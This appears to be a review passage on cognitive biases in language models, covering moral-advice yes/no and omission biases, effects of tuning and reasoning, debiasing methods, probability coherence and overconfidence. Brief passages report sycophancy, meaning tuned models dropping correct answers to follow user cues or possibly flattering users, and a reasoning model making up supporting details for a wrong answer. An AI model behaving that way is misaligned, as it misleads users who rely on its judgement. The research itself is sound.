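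In the first study, 285 people from a representative sample of the United States and the four models answered 22 dilemmas. Nine of these set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or to legalise medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did this whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following does not explain it.

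A preference for the word "no" could explain it, though. If every question asks whether to act, a model that favours inaction and a model that favours saying "no" give the same answers. The second study, with 474 people, therefore included reworded questions in which the answers "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. Suppose a user is in an important meeting when their roommate needs help, and a model answers both versions many times:

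| Question | Answers "no" | Answers "yes" | Recommends staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I leave the meeting to help? | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Do I stay in the meeting? | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The model recommends staying 70 percent of the time on average and says "no" 60 percent of the time. An experimenter who asked only the first question would have concluded that it recommends staying 80 percent of the time. Reverse-keyed items on a questionnaire also separate what a respondent prefers from how it tends to answer.

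The models showed both tendencies. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Changing whether "yes" or "no" endorsed an option shifted people's choices by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four models' choices shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A user could therefore get opposite advice from the same model by asking "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?".

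Asking both questions still does not prove omission bias, because the model might rate the meeting as more important than the roommate. To rule this out, experimenters also have to change which option counts as doing nothing. If the user is already with the roommate and the meeting has not started, staying to help requires no action. In questions of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it did not. This is strong evidence of omission bias in those models, because the benefit to others was similar in both cases and only the need to act changed.

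Later models may not have the same biases, and not every model of that period favoured "no". Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o mini kept answering "yes" to a moral question even in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Regardless of the model, experimenters who ask a moral question in only one form cannot tell a moral preference from a preference for a word.

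### Memorised vignettes

Contamination affects the Linda problem as much as the disease problem. A model may pick the feminist bank teller because its training text contains that well-known mistake, or the bank teller because the text explains why that answer is correct. Binz and Schulz raised this problem themselves. GPT-3's failures on altered versions may mean that it partly relied on memory, but weak reasoning could also have caused them.

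A researcher could write a new vignette with the same logic by describing a man who collects old maps and asking whether he is more likely to be a dentist or a dentist who belongs to a hiking club. Hagendorff and Fabi had assistants write items like this so that models could not simply recall the original answers.

A model can still learn the form of a problem when the wording is new. When Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples into GPT-3's prompt, its share of correct answers rose to 77.5 percent, about the same as ChatGPT's. Training on many problems of the same form might therefore have improved ChatGPT's answers without making it more reflective in general. Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI trained the newer models on these particular tests. They suspect that general training in step-by-step reasoning was responsible, but their experiment cannot distinguish between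 the two explanations.

The trolley problem shows how much naming a famous vignette can matter. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Earlier researchers had told models that they knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said "yes" less often than a reasoning model, and the researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian (more willing to sacrifice one person to save several). Himmelreich repeated the test with four versions of the prompt.

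| Version | GPT-4o says "yes" |
|---|---|
| Original | 14% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% |
| Full description instead of the name | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible" instead of "Should I" | 99% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of its replies to the original prompt, so the low rate of "yes" did not show moral opposition to pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes the result to the request for advice, which he thinks triggered the model's safety training. But GPT-4o answered "yes" every time to the version with the full description, which also asked for advice, so the request cannot be the whole cause. Changing either the name or the question was enough to remove the effect.

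In the footbridge dilemma, someone has to push a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. GPT-4o did not recommend pushing in any version of the prompt. The reasoning model o3-mini recommended it 2 percent of the time with the original prompt and 71 percent with a full description. Results also varied between runs of the same prompt. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" on the original trolley prompt had been 30 percent nine days earlier, with the same version of the model.

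Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, replaced the trolley in the trolley problem with a crashing plane. GPT-4o chose to act in all its replies to the ordinary version and in 75 percent of its replies to the plane version. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the share fell from 100 to 46 percent. These drops would be expected if the models had learned an answer to the famous case, but three smaller Qwen models chose to act every time in both versions. People might also judge the two cases differently, so without a human comparison it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects a flaw in the models.

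Reworded vignettes also need the ordinary checks on format. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) rejects earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements because relabelling the options can change models' answers. An experimenter who changes the story and the labels together cannot tell which one changed the answer.

### Disputes over the standard of correctness

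Even with new vignettes and balanced formats, calling a shift in answers a bias assumes that both versions should get the same answer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question this assumption in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. In one of their examples, people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to an equally good one with a 10 percent mortality rate. They argue that a doctor may choose the positive description because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so the wording can be useful to the patient.

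The same argument applies to the anchoring test. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw the number come from a wheel of fortune, so they had good reason to ignore it. The model, playing a marketing manager, is given a question about spending more than 87 percent of the budget. That could reasonably be taken as a sign that a high figure is under discussion, and a person in a real meeting would probably take it that way. Experimenters could test this by telling the model that a random number generator produced the figure. The defence would fail if the answers still moved towards that figure.

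Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias is not neutral. If a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one, staying on course reflects an inaction bias, but swerving is also a moral choice. This is a good reason to use the word "bias" carefully for the omission results. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that shares this belief has not made a logical mistake. It is harder to defend a model that almost always recommends helping when helping means staying put, but only half the time when helping means getting up, because the help harms no one in either case.

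The objection is much weaker against the yes-no bias. Somebody who thinks the user should stay in the meeting ought to answer "no" to "Do I leave?" and "yes" to "Do I stay?", whatever their moral theory. Choosing an option because of its label is just as hard to defend. To study these effects, researchers need only assume that an adviser should not contradict itself, whereas experiments on omission, loss aversion or stereotypes rely on a contested view about morality, risk or evidence. The large batteries add all these biases into one total, which mixes plain inconsistencies with answers that reasonable people would defend.

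### The same error from a different cause

Psychologists often explain people's errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test by saying that a quick, effortless process suggests an answer and people don't make the effort to check it. Hagendorff and Fabi call GPT-3's errors "intuitive" but state that nothing like a feeling of ease occurs inside the model. To look for the cause of the errors, they changed the part of each question that seemed to mislead the model. When they removed the phrase "more than" from problems like the one about the rice cooker, GPT-3 answered all of them correctly. When they broke the pattern of repeated numbers in another type of problem ("2 cleaners 2 hours to clean 2 rooms"), it got 86 percent right.

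So GPT-3 could do the arithmetic, but particular features of the wording caused its errors. The same features mislead people, since the phrase "more than" tempts them to solve an easier subtraction problem. At this level, the causes look similar in people and GPT-3, but the experiment does not show why the features had this effect. A person may avoid the harder calculation because it takes effort, while GPT-3 may have learned that numbers in such a phrase usually call for subtraction.

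The errors on false-premise questions may have a cause with no obvious human counterpart. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that few texts contain a question followed by a reply that challenges it, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to answer as if the premise were true. This would explain why GPT-3 described where a whale's gills are even though it had learned that whales have none. People who answer such questions have often just not noticed the false premise. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could present the same questions as part of a quiz about trick questions, where replies often challenge the premise. The model should improve if it was following a conversational pattern.

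Cheung and colleagues traced the yes-no bias to the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which suggests that the bias has a cause people do not share. If the causes differ, a remedy that works for people may fail for a model.

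## Experiments on what produces and what reduces the biases

Experimenters can test whether an explanation of a human bias also fits a model by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the model's bias changes. They have varied models' training, let them reason longer, tried remedies that reduce bias in people, and altered the models' activations.

### What training contributes

Early evidence suggested that instruction tuning adds biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran classic experiments on base models and their instruction-tuned versions. One tested the certainty effect, people's strong preference for a sure thing. The control question offers a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain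 $3,000. People often take the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the sure $3,000 in the second. Another experiment tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

The scores below measure how much more often a model gave the answer the bias favours on treatment questions than on control questions.

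| Bias | GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3.5 (tuned) | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 (tuned) | Mistral (base) | Mistral Instruct (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | .00 | .67 | .09 | .17 | .03 | .29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | .00 | .21 | −.03 | .50 | .01 | .26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | .04 | .65 | .03 | .39 | .05 | .31 |

A model that answers at random also scores zero, so a base model's score near zero does not mean that it reasoned well. Tuning may have made the models capable enough to understand the questions, which they must do before the content can mislead them.

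*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes a better test, which used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. After tuning, T5 showed the certainty effect (.17) and belief bias on valid arguments (.50), while OLMo scored in the opposite direction on both (−.13 and −.32). The difference could have come from the base models, the tuning data, or chance.

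To measure the effect of chance, the team first tuned each base model three times on its own data, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. Scores on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge did. Some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another, so a single training run is an unreliable measure of any particular bias. Averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original tuned models at .49 for OLMo and .59 for T5.

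In the second step, the team swapped the tuning data, so that OLMo was tuned on T5's examples and T5 on OLMo's. They then checked whether bias patterns were more alike among models with the same base model or among models with the same tuning data. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model scored .104, grouping by tuning data .028, and random grouping .014. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups, without information about their base model or tuning data, almost reproduced the division by base model. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

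The base model therefore mattered more than the tuning data, but .104 is a low score. Models with the same base were on average only 11 percent closer to one another than to models with the other base. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which feature of a base model matters.

The two studies are compatible. The base versions of OLMo and T5 had bias scores near zero, so tuning made the biases appear, but the base model largely determined which ones. Itzhak and colleagues call the underlying tendency a latent bias, although they did not look for it inside the models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that values can persist through training in a similar way. Some reward models, which score replies during the training of other models, still reflected the values of their base model after training on more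 than 630,000 preference judgements.

Pretraining matters less for biases that consist of following a hint. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested cues such as a suggested answer, and most of the base models almost never followed them. After training on example replies, models abandoned an answer they knew in favour of the cue 57.7 percent of the time, up from 5.3 percent. The base models' activations also contained little trace of these biases, except for the bias towards a suggested answer. Tuning seems to create much of this behaviour rather than bring out something already there.

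### Whether longer thinking helps

Dual-process theories, which date back to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s, hold that biases arise when people fail to check a quick first answer. These theories call the fast, automatic process System 1 and the slower, more effortful one System 2, which can monitor and sometimes override System 1 (*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against treating the two systems as sharply separate parts of the mind. Experiments can still test the theory's prediction that longer reasoning should reduce a model's biases if the model's written reasoning works like System 2.

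Kraishan designed his October 2026 study mainly to test this prediction. He gave seven models 30 vignettes on six biases, comparing reasoning models from four families with matched models that answered without extended reasoning. He collected ten answers per condition, for a total of 12,350 calls. He also varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens and measured how many tokens the models actually used.

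| Model | Average tokens at a limit of 0 | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 did not reason eight times as long in the last column as in the middle one, although the limit was eight times as high. Kraishan left out the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 at a limit of 0 because their reasoning could not be switched off.

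The reasoning models were not less biased. In all four families, the average size of the bias score was slightly larger in the reasoning model, with a combined difference of 0.031 (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074). Bias did not reliably shrink in any model as it used more tokens. Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16.

The study used only five vignettes per bias, so it could easily miss a real reduction in one of the six biases. The overall average is hard to interpret because maximising expected payoffs also produces a negative score on the loss-aversion items, so better calculation could make a model look more biased. Anchoring does not have this problem, and it did not decline either. But no model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens in any condition, so much longer reasoning might still help.

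Other results on anchoring are inconsistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models followed anchors less than other models. In a third, stronger GPT models kept following anchors even when told to think step by step or to ignore them.

Reasoning can also reduce one influence while strengthening another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some saw a preselected product, and others saw a cue based on social influence. Both changed what the agents bought. With high reasoning, the preselected product had less effect and the social cue had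 more.

The weaker effect of preselection fits the dual-process prediction, because people tend to accept defaults without thinking. The stronger effect of the social cue may not be an error, since other shoppers' choices can be evidence of a product's quality and an agent that thinks carefully may have reason to follow them. Both changes are averages across models. The effect of preselection weakened mainly in the larger models, and the effect of the social cue grew mainly in the smaller ones.

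Longer reasoning sometimes only reinforces a model's first guess. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, declined to answer a factual question after brief reasoning because it was unsure. With more reasoning, it became gradually more confident in a wrong answer. The paper compares this to confirmation bias, because the model recalled or made up details that supported its initial belief.

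### Remedies that work for people

When someone guesses the same quantity several times, the average is often more accurate than a single guess because some errors cancel out. Psychologists call this the crowd within. Jhang tried to reproduce the benefit by asking models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it was that Tomasz, described as a keen birdwatcher, both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2 percent when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 percent, so the extra estimates made almost no difference in this example.

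The method had no consistent benefit across six model configurations. Only one of the 45 tests that Jhang specified in advance found an effect clearly larger than the minimum considered important, and that effect was harmful. In this test, models learned how a situation had turned out and then gave the probability of that outcome, which should be 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The effect on anchoring also varied by model. On an index where 1 means that estimates move in full proportion to the anchor, Qwen3 8B improved from .95 to .34, while gpt-oss-120b worsened from .04 to .20.

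In a follow-up with four models, Jhang compared several ways of asking the questions in two tasks. In one, models updated a probability after new evidence. In the other, they calculated the overall chance of success from either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Request | Error in updating | Error in overall chance | Gap between the two wordings |
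|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic written out first | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased all three errors by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 point, so the request must have changed the estimates themselves. One likely reason the human remedy works poorly on models is that a model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so their errors are not independent. Asking in separate conversations would be closer to asking a person on different days.

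Writing out the arithmetic eliminated the framing effect because both wordings lead to the same sum. This is good evidence that deliberation can correct a bias when a calculation gives the answer. In the disease problem, however, arithmetic can show that the two descriptions are equivalent but not which programme to prefer.

Kraishan tried a simpler remedy for anchoring, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its original size. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), and two of the seven models did not improve. Even if the reduction is real, it is too small to be of much use.

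Techniques for reducing stereotyping have worked better. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five interventions from social psychology into prompt examples, training data and instructions for revising an answer (guided revision). Across three models and five tests of bias, guided revision ranked among the two best methods, both alone and combined with training. The best result was an average bias of 2 percent with 90 percent accuracy on reasoning tests. However, guided revision may work in models for a different reason than the original interventions work in people, because it also gives the model a second attempt with instructions on what to correct.

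Researchers can also train a model so that following a cue brings no reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained a small Qwen model on questions with claims about what most people believe. The claims supported right and wrong answers equally often, so agreeing with the majority did not help. The model became more accurate when cues were misleading. It also resisted appeals to authority and distractions, neither of which had appeared in its training. The method assumes only that models learn to use whatever predicts reward, and does not need a theory of intuition or effort.

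### Changing the activations

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for biases inside two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They divided biases into four families: judgement (such as anchoring), information processing (such as the order in which products appear), social stereotypes, and response habits (such as choosing the first option).

They first tested whether instructions could reduce the biases in these two models and GPT-4o mini. The instructions strongly reduced the preference for the first option but made judgement biases slightly worse, with accuracy falling by 4.4 percent.

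The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a prompt encourages a bias. The first probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but mostly because only the unbiased prompts contained an instruction to think carefully. In a second version, both prompts contained guidance. For judgement biases, the guidance in one prompt was that past examples are often reliable indicators of future performance, and in the other that they are not. The new probes averaged 97.8 percent accuracy. However, the two prompts still contain opposite advice, so a probe could succeed by detecting the advice even if the model's judgement was unaffected.

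Activation steering gives more direct evidence of cause. Subtracting the direction linked to a bias from the model's activations reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. But the learned directions achieved only 1.6 percent more than random ones, and a direction taken from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's processing in general. Steering hardly reduced Llama's performance on other tasks, but steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points.

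Huang and colleagues see a parallel with dual-process theory. Judgement and information-processing biases resisted instructions and needed strong steering, which they liken to automatic errors, while social and response biases were easier to correct. But they steered only two models and used a different dataset and scoring method for each family of biases, so the difference could equally come from the tests. Their steering also worked only slightly better than steering in random directions, so it is hard to treat the best settings as evidence about how a bias works.

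### Biased messages from users

Most experiments put a vignette at the start of a conversation, but a real user may already have said something biased. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether models pick up such biases. They gave eight models, all now old, vignettes on nine biases in three conditions: with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed one of the nine biases. The neutral message is a control that separates the effect of a biased remark from the effect of any earlier message.

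The table shows the average size of the bias score, regardless of direction, in four of the models.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .350 | .436 | .401 |
| GPT-4o | .378 | .397 | .378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .433 | .458 | .467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .393 | .293 | .330 |

A neutral message increased the bias score in seven of the eight models. Replacing it with a biased one reduced the score significantly in five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the presence of a message increased the score, and the biased content partly offset that increase. A study without the neutral condition would have attributed the net increase to the biased content. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obviously biased remark triggers resistance that models learned in training.

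The increase after a neutral message may partly reflect erratic answers, which can raise a score that includes the size of a bias but not its direction. The same applies to the averages that Malberg and colleagues reported.

Models also did not adopt the particular bias that the user expressed. If they had, a message showing loss aversion would have increased the model's loss aversion more than messages showing other biases did. In Llama 3.1 8B, messages that matched the bias being measured changed its score by −0.020 and non-matching messages changed it by −0.026, a difference well within chance. The other models gave similar results. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the easiest bias to increase, but messages expressing any of the nine biases tended to increase it.

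### Which explanations survive

The evidence does not support the general dual-process prediction that longer reasoning reduces bias. Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken anchoring, and it made shopping agents more responsive to social cues. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower prediction, that reasoning helps when a known procedure leads to the answer and the model carries it out. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) fits this pattern better because it treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing a long chain of thought, with no separate System 2. On this account, a model could learn to write out a sum without learning to discount an irrelevant number.

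Loss aversion may have a different cause in models than in people. In people, it is usually explained by a loss weighing more heavily than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models copy what they read about human behaviour, even when that behaviour reveals no preference. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits in their own choices.

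In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion before deciding whether to accept gambles. One summary reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The stronger the reported effect, the more loss-averse the models' choices were, even though the research described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so imitating the participants was a reasonable way to follow the instructions. The currency experiment is better evidence of copying because it had no such instruction.

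Both experiments show models copying from a prompt. If copying also explains their ordinary biases, they must be copying from training data. To test this, researchers could train two base models from scratch, one with and one without texts that describe or display loss aversion, then tune them identically and compare their choices. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining models on different data but judged it too expensive.

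## Studies of how models judge probabilities, risks and their own certainty

Researchers can check a judgement of how likely a gamble is to pay off, whereas they cannot easily call a choice between gambles wrong. Comparing the judgement with what happens tests its accuracy, and comparing it with the respondent's other estimates tests coherence. Researchers can also compare a model's estimates with people's, but this tests only how similar they are, and people are often wrong.

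### Whether probabilities fit together

Judgements are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For any two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model estimates the probability of rain tomorrow at .6, of wind at .5, of both at .4, and of at least one of them at .6. The first two probabilities minus the last two should equal zero, but .6 + .5 − .4 − .6 = .1, so at least one of the four judgements must be wrong. The check doesn't show which one, but evaluators can apply it before they know tomorrow's weather.

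In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied eight such identities to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Their questions covered 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. In people, the identity above averages close to zero. A second identity, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), should also equal zero, but people's judgements average above zero. All four models showed this pattern, though larger models came closer to zero.

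One explanation of the human pattern is that people estimate a probability from a small sample of cases and then pull the estimate towards the middle:

average judgement = (N × belief + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of cases and β is the strength of the pull towards .5. Suppose N = 8, β = 1, and someone holds coherent underlying beliefs of .6 for rain, .5 for wind, .3 for both and .8 for either. Their stated judgements average .58, .50, .34 and .74. The first identity still comes to zero (.58 + .50 − .34 − .74), because it adds two judgements and subtracts two. The second adds two and subtracts only one. For wind without rain, the underlying belief is .2 and the average judgement is .26, so the second identity comes to .58 + .26 − .74 = .10.

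A model that answered .5 to every question would also satisfy the first identity, and would deviate from the second by .5. Satisfying the first is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are coherent, and deviating in a human-like pattern is weak evidence that it estimates them the way people do.

Newer models do well on the simplest checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, which people break in the Linda problem. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it, and two other models broke it 5 and 10 percent of the time. All five did worse on a less famous rule, that a larger dose of a cause should make its effect more likely. They put the probabilities in the wrong order in 28 to 33 percent of those tests. That rule is an assumption about causes rather than a law of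 probability, so some of these answers may be defensible.

The method used to obtain a model's probabilities can also affect their consistency. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum was off by .122 on average when the model wrote its probabilities out, and by .293 when the researchers calculated them from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". With the second method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The model ran with reasoning switched off, and the paper cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this kind of check almost perfectly.

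Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of models' probabilities by the profit a bettor could make from it. If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, someone who treats them as prices can place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes a profit whatever happens. Models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. One model gave .4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, .3833 for 0 to 1, and .8167 for −1 to 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to .7833. Someone who bets on both, and against the third, gains .0334 in every case, or about .011 per unit staked if the three bets share one unit equally.

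Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from .002 per unit for GPT-OSS-120B to .199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence. When it answered all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Most users ask one question at a time, so they would not get this benefit.

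Irrelevant notes in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B up to ten times less coherent. Notes that expressed optimism about the stock or gave a self-confessed amateur's gut feeling of "around 70%" reduced coherence the most, but a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent also clearly reduced it. A battery level is not a plausible hint about the answer, unlike the figure in the marketing-budget test of anchoring. Andrews and Sarkar report only the effect on coherence, not whether the answers moved towards 70.

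A harder test requires the model to infer something it has not been told. For example, a model might read a news source's track record and judge that the source has a .7 probability of being careful. It might also judge that the source's latest claim has a .9 probability of being true if the source is careful and .5 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be .7 × .9 + .3 × .5 = .78. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for all these probabilities in separate conversations and compared each model's direct estimate of the overall probability with the calculated one. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent gaps from those that depend on phrasing.

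| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

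DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent gap gives more weight to large misses. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings would probably remove more of GLM's. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but longer reasoning did not go with smaller gaps when one model answered rewordings of the same question either. This fits Kraishan's finding that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.

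Incoherence is a useful sign of inaccuracy. In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong. But coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

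### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Someone is well calibrated if the answers they are 80 percent sure of are right 80 percent of the time. Psychologists measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right, so a person who is 85 percent sure on average and gets 70 of 100 questions right is overconfident by 15 points. For quantities, they ask for a range that the respondent is, for example, 90 percent sure contains the answer. Over many questions, 90 percent of these ranges should contain the answer.

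When models estimate quantities, the ranges they give are much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99 percent intervals on estimation questions. The intervals contained the right answer only 65 percent of the time. A model could pass this test by giving extremely wide ranges, so the team also used a score that penalises width. Adjusting the intervals statistically raised the hit rate to 99 percent and improved that score by 54 percent. The test measures how accurately a model judges its own uncertainty. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better.

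*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested people and models on the same questions. People answered 66 percent correctly and were far less overconfident than models of similar accuracy. For nearly 35 percent of their answers, people put their chance of being right at 50:50. When they were completely sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They were less overconfident overall because their overconfidence shrank as their confidence fell.

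The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to models. It cites a 2024 study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models were both overconfident, but their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. These findings are compatible because distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is separate from calibration. For example, a model that assigns 95 percent confidence to its right answers and 90 percent to its wrong ones separates the two perfectly but is badly overconfident about its errors.

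Some of the overconfidence seems to arise because the model gave the answer itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model's confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60 percent when they were presented as its own. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on hard tasks. A user who wants a more realistic estimate could therefore paste the answer into a new conversation as their own, although the model might then overrate it to flatter them.

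### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future rule out contamination, because nobody knows the answers yet. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not).

If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and only the first two happen, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. The Brier score is their average, 0.047. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score also depends on how confident a forecast is. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that put the same event at 0.55 and 0.95. Both predict that it will happen, but if it does, their squared errors are 0.2025 and 0.0025, and if it doesn't, 0.3025 and 0.9025.

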